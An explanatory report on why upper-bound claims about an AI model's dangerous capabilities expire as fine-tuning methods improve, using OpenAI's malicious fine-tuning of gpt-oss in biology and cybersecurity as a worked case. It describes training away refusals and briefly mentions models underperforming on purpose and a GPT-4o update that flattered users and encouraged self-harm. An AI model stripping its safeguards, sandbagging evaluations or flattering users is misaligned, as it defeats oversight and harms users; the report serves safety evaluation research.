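# Fine-tuning techniques invented after an evaluation, and how long upper-bound claims about a model's capabilities stay valid

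## What a fine-tuning upper bound claims and why it depends on its date

Before releasing an artificial intelligence (AI) model, a developer may want to know how dangerous someone could deliberately make it. One way to find out is to train the model further in a dangerous field, such as biology or hacking, and measure the result. The developer then makes an upper-bound claim by presenting that score as the most that outsiders could achieve. The claim depends on the training methods, data and prices at the time of the test, all of which keep changing after the release.

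A model of this kind consists of its weights, the numbers it learned in training. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. Training a leading model from scratch costs tens of millions of dollars or more. Fine-tuning, which is further training of the finished model on a smaller, chosen set of data or tasks, costs far less. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) puts its computing cost at typically under 1% of that of the original training, and sometimes under 0.01%. The paper counts fine-tuning among post-training enhancements, which are any techniques that improve a model after its initial training. These also include better prompts, web browsers and other tools, and scaffolding (software around the model that splits a task into steps and passes information between them).

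A model's score on a test depends on elicitation, the tester's effort to bring out the model's best performance through training, prompting or tools. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers that evaluate AI, treats a capability claim that doesn't describe the elicitation used as a claim only about a testing configuration.

The clearest reason for a developer to test something other than the version it releases is that developers train models to refuse dangerous requests. A model that declines every question about pathogens scores zero on a test of pathogen knowledge, whatever it knows. Outsiders who have the weights can train the refusals away and teach the model new skills. A developer that wants to know what the modified model could do has to do the same, but few report having done so. *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*, a post by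 a former OpenAI employee, argued that only OpenAI had committed to testing versions trained for a specific dangerous task, and that its public reports left it unclear whether it had followed through. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, know of only one leading open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, with published results of adversarial fine-tuning from before its release.

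### The inability argument

The score matters because developers use it as evidence in a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as a structured, evidenced argument that a system is safe enough in a given operational context. Aviation and nuclear power already use them. *Safety Cases* (2024) sorts the arguments for AI into four kinds, illustrated by reasons a diamond may be safe from a robber: the robber is an infant (inability), he is in jail (control), he does not steal (trustworthiness), or the head of a security service vouches for the diamond's safety (deference). In an inability argument, a developer claims that a model lacks the capability to cause a given harm, even with every safeguard removed. This requires a threshold, the level of capability at which the developer or a regulator treats a model as dangerous, and evidence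 that the model falls below it.

In 2024 developers largely relied on inability arguments, openly or by implication, according to both *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) and *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024). Hosted models, which run on the developer's own servers, have since begun to grow too capable for such arguments. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) notes that OpenAI was already treating ChatGPT agent as "High" capability in biology, the level at which a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. Once a model reaches that level, its developer has to argue from safeguards instead. Safeguards offer little support for open-weight models, because users can switch off any filter outside the model and, as Casper and colleagues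 stress, enough fine-tuning will undo any protection trained into it. The safety case for an open-weight model therefore rests almost entirely on inability.

*Safety Cases* lists the premises the argument needs. A red team (people whose job is to attack the system) must have identified the ways someone could cause a catastrophe with an unrestricted model, and must be about as good at this as the real adversaries. It must have designed proxy tasks, which are harmless stand-ins chosen so that a model unable to do them could not do the real thing. The model must fail these tasks even after fine-tuning on them, and fine-tuning must reliably bring out abilities of this sort. Finally, the model must keep failing as it learns or as people modify it "during the deployment window". This last premise is a forecast, while evaluators can gather direct evidence for the others on the day of the test.

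### The claim as an inequality

Let $S(t)$ be the best score that anyone could get from a fixed set of weights, within a fixed budget, using the methods known at time $t$. The developer runs its evaluation at time $t_0$ and obtains a score $M$. It used some of the methods known at the time and stayed within the budget, so, lucky runs aside,

$$M \le S(t_0).$$

Methods accumulate. Whatever worked on these weights last year works on them today, and so $S(t)$ never falls. (Strictly, this needs a proviso. If the budget is in dollars and computing becomes dearer, $S(t)$ can dip for a while. An evaluator who ignores the dip errs on the side of caution.)

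Let $T$ be the score that corresponds to the threshold. The upper-bound claim holds at time $t$ only if $S(t) < T$. Two differences separate the measured score from $S(t)$. One is the measurement and elicitation error, $E = S(t_0) - M$, the amount by which the developer fell short of the best result then possible. The other is drift, $D(t) = S(t) - S(t_0)$, the rise since then in the best result attainable from unchanged weights. Substituting gives the condition

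$$M + E + D(t) < T.$$

The developer knows $M$ but not $E$, although $E$ is fixed from the day of the test. $D(t)$ is the only term on the left that depends on the date. It starts at zero and can only grow.

Suppose the threshold is 60 points, the fine-tuned model scored 45, and the developer is confident that its fine-tuning missed no more than 6. That leaves a margin of 9 points for better fine-tuning methods. If those methods add 1.5 points a month, the claim fails after six months, though it would fail immediately if someone published a technique worth ten points. A model that scored 15 under the same conditions would have a margin of 39 points, which would last 26 months at the same monthly rate. How long a claim lasts therefore depends on the distance to the threshold as much as on the speed of research, so no single expiry period suits every model.

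The budget is part of the claim. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, wrote in a call for research proposals that capability evaluations should aim at reliable upper bounds "within available budgets". It also described current evaluations as closer to snapshots than to guides to future development. If someone spends ten times the stated budget and crosses the threshold, they have not refuted the claim as worded, though they may well have shown that the developer's budget was too small. The inequality can also hold when $T$ is in the wrong place on the scale. If the proxy tasks represent the real harm poorly, a model can satisfy the inequality and still be dangerous.

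### Why an outsider may beat the measured score

If an outsider working within the same budget gets more capability out of the weights than the developer did, there are three possible reasons, and the right response depends on which one applies.

The developer may have missed a method that existed at the time, or used it badly. Goemans and colleagues call this prosaic underelicitation, to distinguish it from the hypothetical case of a model underperforming on purpose. Their most demanding standard is that evaluators should ideally continue until no known approach would predictably bring a large improvement. An evaluator who meets this standard can still lack the right data. For example, a state may hold a private database of software vulnerabilities, and fine-tuning on better examples gives better results. If the database existed on the day of the test, the shortfall is part of $E$, and the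 true bound was already higher than the developer believed.

A new method or source of data may also have appeared after the evaluation. The standard of Goemans and colleagues refers to *known* approaches, so a developer could follow it perfectly and its result could still be out of date a year later.

The same budget may also buy more training later. A run that cost five million dollars at the time of the test was too expensive for a one-million-dollar budget, but it would fit within that budget if its price fell by 80%, even without new techniques.

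An upper-bound claim expires only when new fine-tuning methods or data appear or prices fall. These changes mean the evaluation should be rerun, but they don't cast doubt on the procedure behind it. If the evaluation missed a method that already existed, it was faulty from the start, and every other claim the developer reached by the same procedure is in doubt.

Real cases can be hard to classify as drift or error. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) cites a test in which OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a set of buffer overflows, a common class of memory bug. A later project, Naptime, gave the same model new scaffolding, and it exploited 71% at the first attempt and 100% with several attempts. Barnett and Thiergart present this as under-elicitation. The scaffolding came later, which would make the gain drift, but if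 its components were already available at the time of the first test, a more diligent evaluator could have combined them, and much of the gain was error from the start. The increase from 71% to 100% came from extra attempts, which cost extra money. Nobody fine-tuned the model in either test, so the case is evidence that a model can do much more than a test shows without any change to its weights, and weaker evidence about how much serious fine-tuning would change a score.

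### Lower bound or ceiling

Davidson and colleagues conclude that developers should treat any measurement of dangerous capabilities as a lower bound. In the work they reviewed, newer enhancements often improved on older ones. For example, researchers refined the technique of asking a model to reason step by step in several successive papers, and checking mathematical solutions line by line beat the earlier practice of checking only the final answer. Researchers also combined enhancements, and larger models often gained more from them than small ones. Since most enhancements cost little, many people can look for new ones. A model could therefore become significantly more capable in some areas with only minor changes, and a test run today cannot include a technique that nobody has invented. Davidson and colleagues advise developers to test with the best available enhancements and to act at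 a capability level below the one that worries them.

Barnett and Thiergart go further and argue that evaluations cannot establish upper bounds at all, because there is no principled way to tell whether a tester has elicited a model's full capability. In the terms above, $E$ has no known limit, even on the day of the test.

The case for calling $M$ a ceiling is that, for misuse, what matters is the best score a likely adversary would reach, $A(t)$. An evaluator with more skill, better data and more computing power than any such adversary may well obtain an $M$ above $A(t_0)$, even if it is below $S(t_0)$. Wallace and colleagues describe their tests of gpt-oss as a study of the ceiling for misuse on roughly these grounds. They used OpenAI's most effective internal training methods and assumed a skilled adversary with a seven-figure budget, but conceded that they might have undershot the maximum.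 Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) similarly treats testing as sufficient if it covers the enhancement that a motivated bad actor would carry out. It acknowledges that there is always another way to improve a score, so there is no clear point at which to stop. Barnett and Thiergart themselves accept that misuse testing can work in principle, provided that evaluators are better than attackers at finding dangerous capabilities.

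So the same number can be a lower bound on what is possible and a ceiling on what a given group can do. The remaining disagreement is about the future. Using the lower bound to argue for caution assumes that further enhancements will come, that they will work in the dangerous domain, and that they will be large enough to matter given the distance from the threshold. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that some past enhancements look like one-time gains, that they suspect diminishing returns when several serve the same task, and that they do not know how much improvement is available in total. Calling the number a ceiling requires the strong assumption that the evaluator's lead will last for as long as people rely on the claim. The lead, $M - A(t_0)$, is fixed on the day of the test, whereas adversaries go on collecting published methods, better data and cheaper computing. The word "ceiling"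 is therefore defensible if the claim specifies a date and a class of adversary, but otherwise the lower-bound reading is safer.

### Open, hosted and stolen weights

The problem is worst for open-weight models because the developer cannot take them back. When OpenAI's April 2025 update of GPT-4o, a hosted model, flattered users and encouraged self-harm, the company restored an earlier version. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, which Casper and colleagues report is downloaded over three million times a month. An open-weight model's deployment has no end date, and anyone who later acquires the skill may modify it. *Safety Cases* describes two ways developers can support the premise that a model stays incapable. They can monitor its capabilities after deployment and withdraw it if necessary, which requires secure weights, or they can forecast its capabilities and show a comfortable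 margin. Developers who publish the weights can use only the second. Barnett and Thiergart say that attackers who hold the weights are in essentially the same position as the evaluators. This seems too strong on the day of release, since a leading developer has training methods and data that outsiders lack, but it becomes more accurate as the methods spread.

Hosted models face a milder version of the same problem. Some developers let customers fine-tune a model through an online service without releasing the weights, and researchers have used such services to bring out harmful behaviour, sometimes with disguised training data. A new method of choosing data can work there as well as on a downloaded copy. But customers can use only the kinds of training the service offers, and the developer can inspect the data, cut off an account or withdraw the model. Davidson and colleagues accept that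 this supervision could reduce the need for a safety buffer. It helps only if the developer notices that a claim is no longer valid and is willing to act, and Goemans and colleagues point out that commercial incentives strongly discourage a shutdown.

Theft makes a hosted model much like an open one. Barnett and Thiergart reported in 2024 that experts thought determined state actors could steal leading developers' weights, and that a theft might already have happened. A thief escapes all monitoring and can keep the copy until better fine-tuning methods arrive. Thieves are fewer than people who download open models, but they are likely to be better funded, so a budget that seemed generous for an ordinary customer may be far too small for a thief.

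## OpenAI's fine-tuning tests of gpt-oss as a worked case

OpenAI released gpt-oss on 5 August 2025 as two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b. Before the release, its researchers tried to make the larger model as dangerous as they could in biology and cybersecurity, a procedure that Wallace and colleagues call malicious fine-tuning. The results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights. The researchers did not fine-tune the model in this way for AI self-improvement, the only other danger that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (its policy on severe risks) tracks. They judged that gpt-oss was well short of the framework's threshold for self-improvement and that a little more training was unlikely to change that.

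### The assumed adversary

The assumed adversary had technical skill, a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, and strong infrastructure for reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model's successful attempts). The adversary could also collect specialist data, but could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch.

A seven-figure budget can be anything from one million dollars to almost ten. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), training the larger model took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips, which would cost $4.2 million at an assumed rental price of two dollars an hour. An adversary near the top of the range could pay for a run of that size, so they mainly lack the expertise and the money for the failed runs that come first.

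The researchers gave this imagined adversary OpenAI's best internal reinforcement learning system, which trains the company's own reasoning models, and ran gpt-oss at its highest reasoning setting throughout. They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly 0%, and the model kept its score on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions. They then trained it further for each of the two domains. They trained and tested a nearly finished version of gpt-oss, so the study's numbers differ slightly from those in the model card.

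### Biology

For biology, the researchers trained gpt-oss to search the web while reasoning. They used public and internal sets of biology questions and browsing data from Deep Research, OpenAI's research agent. In early experiments, the model lagged human experts most at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, so the researchers had o3, a hosted OpenAI model, insert errors into protocols from the internet and trained gpt-oss to find them.

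On OpenAI's four internal tests, the fine-tuned model beat o3 by one point on tacit laboratory knowledge and scored lower than o3 on the other three. It passed the approximate expert baseline of 20% on long written questions about biological threats. No model reached the expert baseline on either test of debugging protocols. That baseline was 54% on ProtocolQA, which was built from published protocols, and 36.4% (the score of an expert at the 80th percentile) on a new test built from protocols that are not available online.

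Debugging matters more than its share of the tests suggests. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models and reviewed OpenAI's method, notes that o3 had already exceeded the expert baseline on three of the four biology tests used to judge it. The exception was ProtocolQA, the debugging test, so it seemed especially important in determining whether OpenAI would class a model as High.

SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four further tests with OpenAI, covering molecular biology, work with pathogens, virology troubleshooting and knowledge that few specialists have. On average, the fine-tuned gpt-oss performed about as well as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528, a Chinese open-weight model, with browsing.

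Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to removing refusals and adding the browsing tool. Using more computation on each answer did not help. Scores on multiple-choice questions stayed flat when the researchers took the most common answer from several copies of the model.

### Cybersecurity

For cybersecurity, the researchers used capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which the solver exploits a deliberately vulnerable program to retrieve a hidden string. They trained the model on 264 challenges that were at high-school or college level or had no difficulty rating, and kept the professional-level ones for the final test. The model had a terminal with standard security software and a web browser that blocked sites containing solutions.

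Training raised the score on professional challenges slightly, by less than the uncertainty in the measurement. OpenAI's model card puts the fine-tuned model 3 points below o3. The researchers also tried five cyber ranges, which are emulated networks where an attacker has to chain many steps together. Every model scored 0% unless it had hints. (The model card reports that no model solved a range even with hints. It covers the release version of gpt-oss, which may explain the difference.)

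They then tried other ways to raise the score, and none added more than four percentage points. One was supervised fine-tuning, in which gpt-oss learned from successful solutions by a precursor of o3. Another had the model propose several next steps and choose among them. They also estimated how far plain repetition would get an attacker. The main results already allow 12 attempts per challenge, and by extrapolation it would take 367 to solve 75% of the professional ones. The estimate comes from fitting the curve

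$$\text{pass@}k = 100\left(1-(1-p)^{k^{\alpha}}\right),$$

where pass@$k$ is the percentage of challenges solved within $k$ attempts, $p$ is the chance of success in one attempt, and $\alpha$ is below one when a model tends to repeat its own mistakes. Setting the left side to 75 and solving for $k$ gives

$$k = \left(\frac{\ln 0.25}{\ln(1-p)}\right)^{1/\alpha}.$$

The number of attempts is therefore sensitive to small advances. If a new training method roughly doubles a small $p$, the 367 attempts fall to about 184 when $\alpha$ is 1, and to about 92 when $\alpha$ is 0.5. Wallace and colleagues think that hundreds of attempts may be feasible for a well-resourced group searching open-source code for vulnerabilities on its own machines, but that needing so many would probably deter anyone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system. A method that cuts the number to a few dozen would weaken that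 deterrent.

### The parts of the result that carry a date

Almost everything that went into these numbers belongs to mid-2025.

| Ingredient | What OpenAI used | What would make it out of date |
|---|---|---|
| Training method | Its best internal reinforcement learning, on top of a nearly finished version of the model | A method that gets more from the same weights |
| Source of synthetic data | o3 for the faulty protocols, a precursor of o3 for the solved hacking challenges | A stronger model that writes better examples |
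| Tools | A browser and a terminal, with simple scaffolding | Better scaffolding, specialist software, new material on the web |
| Comparison models | o3, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking | New releases, or fine-tuning of the old ones |
| Budget | Seven figures in dollars, spent on computing | Cheaper computing, or someone else's published results |

The comparison models went out of date before the study ended. SecureBio compared gpt-oss with DeepSeek R1-0528 because it was the strongest open-weight baseline available. Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, two other Chinese open-weight models, came out after SecureBio finished its analysis. OpenAI added them to its internal tests and found them competitive with the fine-tuned gpt-oss in biology.

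The budget can become obsolete even if prices don't change. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains gpt-oss extensively for its own purposes and publishes the new weights, a case OpenAI's threat model excluded. Anyone could then download those weights, and the seven-figure budget would pay for further training from a much better starting point.

### Which limitations a later advance could remove

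Wallace and colleagues give three reasons why they may have fallen short of the model's maximum. The first is that their data sets were small and patchy. The hacking challenges covered cryptography well but included no real, previously unknown vulnerabilities. This limitation is probably the easiest for outsiders to remove, because data accumulate and people share them. *Cybersecurity AI (CAI) Dataset* (2026) offers recorded sessions of AI systems doing security work as training material. It also proposes a full training sequence, from additional pre-training on security texts to reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check. In 2025, an adversary would have had to assemble much of this alone.

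The tests also used simple scaffolding. Published work had already shown that more elaborate scaffolds, which track progress and delegate tasks to other copies of a model, can improve results. Any improvement they would have given gpt-oss is measurement error that existed on the day of the test. Better scaffolds invented since then would add drift to that error.

The outside review could only partly correct for this. METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11. It declined to apply best-of-N scaffolding, which generates several answers and keeps the best, across all the evaluations. OpenAI had tried it in some of them and expected little from using it in the rest. According to METR, OpenAI would only consider suggestions it could carry out within 14 business days using data it could obtain, so a reviewer who suspected that six months of data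 collection would change the result could not get that tested.

Finally, the researchers did no additional pre-training, the broad initial training from which a model gets most of its knowledge. OpenAI had filtered hazardous biology out of gpt-oss's original training data and cut several other biology data sets by about half. To check whether an adversary might gain by restoring this material, the researchers removed refusals from both gpt-oss and o4-mini, a similar OpenAI model whose biology data had not been halved, and compared them. The two scored about the same in biology. Wallace and colleagues cautiously infer that extra pre-training may not offer easy gains.

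That comparison is good evidence about restoring ordinary biology texts, but weaker evidence about adding a large specialist collection, which nobody tried. Casper and colleagues report that other teams' filters did greatly reduce what models knew about dangerous biology, so the effect may depend on how a developer filters. If OpenAI's filter removed little that mattered, we can learn little about what new material could add from the fact that filtering didn't lower the score. More people could afford to test a specialist collection if computing became cheaper.

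Some of the study's limitations don't depend on when it was done. Most of its tests are harmless stand-ins for the real danger, and new training methods won't change that. The results were also noisy, with uncertainty of several points on some tests, which more questions and more runs would reduce.

### Why the authors expected little headroom

Wallace and colleagues expected further reinforcement learning to bring targeted improvements at most, because gpt-oss had already gone through extensive reinforcement learning on a broad range of tasks. They use this to explain the disappointing cybersecurity result. The original model never refused the hacking tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. The fine-tuned model did not try to browse in 74% of cases, and browsing helped it make progress in only 4%. Most of its failures had little to do with security. It managed its time badly, had trouble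 with its tools, and abandoned promising approaches too early.

Results from a different model fit this explanation. *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes a much smaller open model that received supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning raised its scores on two tests of analysing threat reports by 5.8 and 9.7 points. A model with less prior reinforcement learning should have more room to improve. But these tests don't involve breaking into systems, so the comparison does not settle whether the explanation is right.

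A competing explanation is that 264 challenges were too few, in which case a larger data set would raise the score. If the paper's explanation is right instead, more security data will add little, but any method that makes gpt-oss better at long tasks in general will also make it better at hacking, even if the method wasn't designed for that. Under either explanation, later training could still raise the score. The lack of headroom is a finding about one kind of training applied to one model in 2025, and it is much weaker as a prediction about other kinds of training.

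### Two conclusions that can expire separately

The study reaches an absolute conclusion and a relative one. The absolute conclusion is that the fine-tuned gpt-oss is below the High threshold, because it falls below o3, which OpenAI had already judged to be below High. This conclusion stops being valid when somebody can raise gpt-oss to High. Raising it above o3 would not be enough to invalidate the conclusion, but it would remove the simplest reason for believing that the model is safe.

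How far o3 is below the threshold depends on the domain. OpenAI considered it well below High in cybersecurity, while METR describes it as close in biology. o3 fell short of experts mainly in debugging protocols, so a method that improved this one skill could matter more than one that raised every score a little.

OpenAI has not published the criteria by which it classes a model as High. When METR pressed the point, OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but it did not disclose them or the reasoning behind them. In the inequality from the previous section, people outside OpenAI can estimate the measured score $M$ but do not know the threshold $T$, so they cannot calculate how many points of drift would make the claim false.

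The relative conclusion is that releasing gpt-oss added little to what people could already do with other open-weight models. The fine-tuned version was generally the strongest open model in biology, but another came close on most tests. The comparison also overstated gpt-oss's advantage, because OpenAI fine-tuned only its own model and so underestimated what an adversary could have done with the others. The abstract for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, keeps these findings but replaces the statement about the release decision with the judgement that the "net new harm" from the release is limited.

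New open models usually strengthen this conclusion and do not weaken it. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, from December 2025, scored above OpenAI's GPT-5 on many reasoning tests. With a model like that available, gpt-oss adds less than it did in August 2025.

The relative conclusion would fail if a new technique helped gpt-oss much more than its rivals, and some evidence suggests this can happen. *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (2025) tested four open models on problems from the International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest, with up to 5,000 candidate solutions per problem part. Only gpt-oss-120b showed the potential to reach a gold medal, and the gpt-oss models gained more from additional attempts than the others. Models that perform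 similarly with a few attempts can therefore differ widely with thousands. These were programming problems, so the result does not show that the same gap exists in a dangerous domain.

The relative conclusion can also hold when the absolute one fails. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of open-weight releases could each add only a little but together bring capabilities to High or beyond, without any clear jump. Suppose each new model scores two points above the best existing one. After ten releases, the best open model would score 20 points higher, yet every developer could truthfully claim that its own release added little, and the relative conclusion alone would never give any of them a reason to stop. Wallace and colleagues therefore want developers to consider absolute risk as well as marginal risk.

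### The record of gpt-oss since August 2025

On 29 October 2025, OpenAI released two more models, fine-tuned from gpt-oss to sort content according to a written policy. Its *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) applies the August study's worst-case estimate to them, on the ground that their training included no additional biology or cybersecurity data. That is a sensible reason to think that OpenAI's changes had not made the models more dangerous, but it does not address whether outsiders had found better fine-tuning methods since August. Twelve weeks may be too short for that to matter, but OpenAI could use the same reasoning unchanged after two years.

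A brief search found no later fine-tuned version of gpt-oss with a published biology or cybersecurity result comparable to OpenAI's, and so none above the 2025 figures. *RhythmAI Cybersec 20B*, built on the smaller model for security staff, reports only its training and validation loss, which measure how well it predicts its training material and similar text. Cosine, a software company, describes further training of gpt-oss-120b for programming in *First look* and is confident that more of it would bring the model much closer to the leading ones, though this is a vendor's forecast about its own product. If the forecast proved right, it would bear on the hacking result, because general clumsiness at long tasks caused most of the failures there.

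Results on math problems suggest that gains without further training are limited. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) ran gpt-oss-120b 21 times on 50 olympiad-level problems. With plain voting among several attempts, the model averaged 39.3 correct answers, and its best run got 42. Varying the prompts, the randomness or the mix of strategies did not improve on this. The finding agrees with OpenAI's experience that clever sampling added little, but it covers only changes to how people run the model, not new training methods, which change the weights.

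The absence of a higher published score is weak evidence that the 2025 bound still holds. Outsiders cannot easily produce a comparable number, since OpenAI did not release its fine-tuned weights and some of its biology tests are private. Companies that adapt gpt-oss for customers have little reason to measure how well it assists with dangerous work. People who want to do harm have strong reasons not to publish their results, and a responsible laboratory that found a large increase in biology capability might not publish either.

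The lack of reported gains is a little more informative in cybersecurity, because researchers routinely publish scores on public collections of hacking challenges and gpt-oss is among the most convenient models to try. If there were an easy way to gain 20 points, someone would probably have announced it. In biology the lack of reports shows almost nothing, and the only way to learn whether the August figures still hold is to fine-tune the model again with current methods and repeat the tests.

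## How newer training methods get more from the same weights

Fine-tuning changes how likely a model is to give each possible answer. The methods differ mainly in the training signal, the information that marks some answers as better than others. Trainers first used example answers for the model to imitate, then people's choices between two answers, and more recently programs that check whether an answer is right. Each change removed an obstacle that had kept outsiders from getting better results from a downloaded model.

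### Imitation and human feedback

In supervised fine-tuning, the trainer collects prompts with good answers and adjusts the weights to make those answers more likely. Training minimises the average of $-\log p(y \mid x)$, where $p(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The model generates nothing during this training, so the software is simple and the cost is low. Outsiders with the weights and a set of examples can change a model's behaviour without the data or computing power that went into making it. But *From Search to Decision* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how post-training improves AI search, points out that the examples have to cover the desired behaviour. In a specialist field, that means finding experts to write the examples or a stronger model to copy.

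Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) asks less of people. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, note that comparisons between answers are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations. After some supervised fine-tuning, the model produces pairs of answers and people pick the better one of each pair. The trainer then fits a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices. It gives each answer a score $r(x,y)$, and the usual assumption is that people prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability

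$$\sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

In the last step, the trainer uses reinforcement learning to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\,[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

Here $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy from before this step, and KL measures how far $\pi$ differs from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The number $\beta$ sets how strongly that difference is penalized. Without this penalty, the model could drift towards odd answers that the reward model scores wrongly because it was trained on ordinary ones.

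RLHF removed the need for expert-written answers to every prompt, but small teams struggled to run it. The standard algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), uses four models: $\pi$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the reward model, and a value model that predicts the reward. PPO also requires $\pi$ to generate answers throughout training, which is often unstable.

### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) pursues the same objective without a reward model or reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues start from the known solution to the maximisation above. For any reward $r$, the best model is

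$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}.$$

In other words, the best model takes the reference model's probabilities and scales them up or down according to reward. $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. It is a sum over every possible answer, so it is impractical to compute. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the two models:

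$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The formula for people's choices uses only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt. Since $Z(x)$ depends on the prompt alone, it cancels. Now let $\ell(y) = \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$ be the log-ratio of an answer, which measures how far training has raised or lowered its probability. With $y_w$ for the preferred answer and $y_l$ for the rejected one, the loss for one pair is

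$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\ell(y_w) - \ell(y_l)]\big).$$

Direct preference optimization (DPO) computes its loss from the probabilities that two language models assign to two known answers. It needs no separate reward model because the ratio between the two models' probabilities already defines a reward.

If $\beta = 0.1$ and the log-ratio is $+2$ for the preferred answer and $-1$ for the rejected one, the preferred answer is about 7.4 times as likely as under the reference model, and the rejected one about 0.37 times as likely. The difference between the log-ratios is 3, and multiplying it by $\beta$ gives 0.3. Since $\sigma(0.3) \approx 0.574$, the loss is $-\log 0.574 \approx 0.55$. Before training, both log-ratios are zero and the loss is $\log 2 \approx 0.69$, so the model has made some progress on this pair. The update weights each pair by how badly the model still ranks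 it, and this pair's weight has fallen from 0.5 at the start to $\sigma(-0.3) \approx 0.43$.

Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO did at least as well as PPO on summarisation and single-turn dialogue, with models of up to six billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). To use DPO, an outsider needs only the model, a frozen copy of it and a file of comparisons, and such files are publicly available. But DPO still depends on somebody's preferences, and a preference between two wrong solutions to a hard problem gives little information about the right one.

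### Answers that a program can check

For many tasks in mathematics and programming, trainers can also do without preference data. The reward is 1 if the final answer matches a known solution or the code passes its tests, and 0 otherwise. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) named this approach reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. It requires problems whose answers can be checked automatically and reliably, and enough computing power to generate many attempts. Outsiders no longer have to pay people to judge answers, and errors in an exact check are harder for a model to exploit than errors in a reward model.

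Group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, made this cheaper by removing the value model. In PPO, the value model is typically about as large as the model in training, and its job is to supply a baseline, so that the trainer can reward answers that do better than expected. GRPO samples a group of answers to the same question and uses their average reward as the baseline. The advantage of answer $i$, which determines how strongly training promotes or suppresses it, is

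$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

Suppose the model gives 8 answers and 2 are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 0.433$. Each correct answer gets an advantage of $0.75/0.433 \approx +1.73$, and each wrong one gets $-0.25/0.433 \approx -0.58$. If only one answer were correct, its advantage would be about $+2.65$, so a rare success counts for more. If all 8 were wrong, every advantage would be zero and, as *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) notes, the model would learn nothing from the rewards. The method therefore works only on problems that the model already solves occasionally.

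DeepSeekMath reports that GRPO raised a seven-billion-parameter model's score from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K (school word problems) and from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH (competition problems). The model had already gone through supervised fine-tuning on the same kind of material. The GRPO training used about 144,000 questions, with 64 sampled answers to each.

Among the dangerous domains, hacking suits this method best because a program can easily check whether a model has retrieved a hidden string. Researchers are trying to extend the method to answers that a program cannot easily check, such as advice about a laboratory procedure. *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (2026) derives rewards for open-ended text from reference answers and reports beating every alternative tested on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a 2024 model from Meta, by more than two points. Its open-ended tests cover chat and instruction-following,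 so the result is only weak evidence that the method would work in biology. The choice of reward also matters a great deal. With a random reward, GRPO cut the same model's average on those tests from 40.9 to 12.7.

### Newer recipes on weights already released

These methods matter for an upper-bound claim if outsiders can apply them to old weights and get better results than the model's developer did. Tülu 3 was an early test of this. Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024, both as base weights (the model before any fine-tuning) and in tuned "Instruct" versions. That November, researchers at the Allen Institute for AI published the Tülu 3 models, which they made from the same base weights using supervised fine-tuning, DPO and then reinforcement learning on checkable answers. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the last stage used only about 10,000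 prompts.

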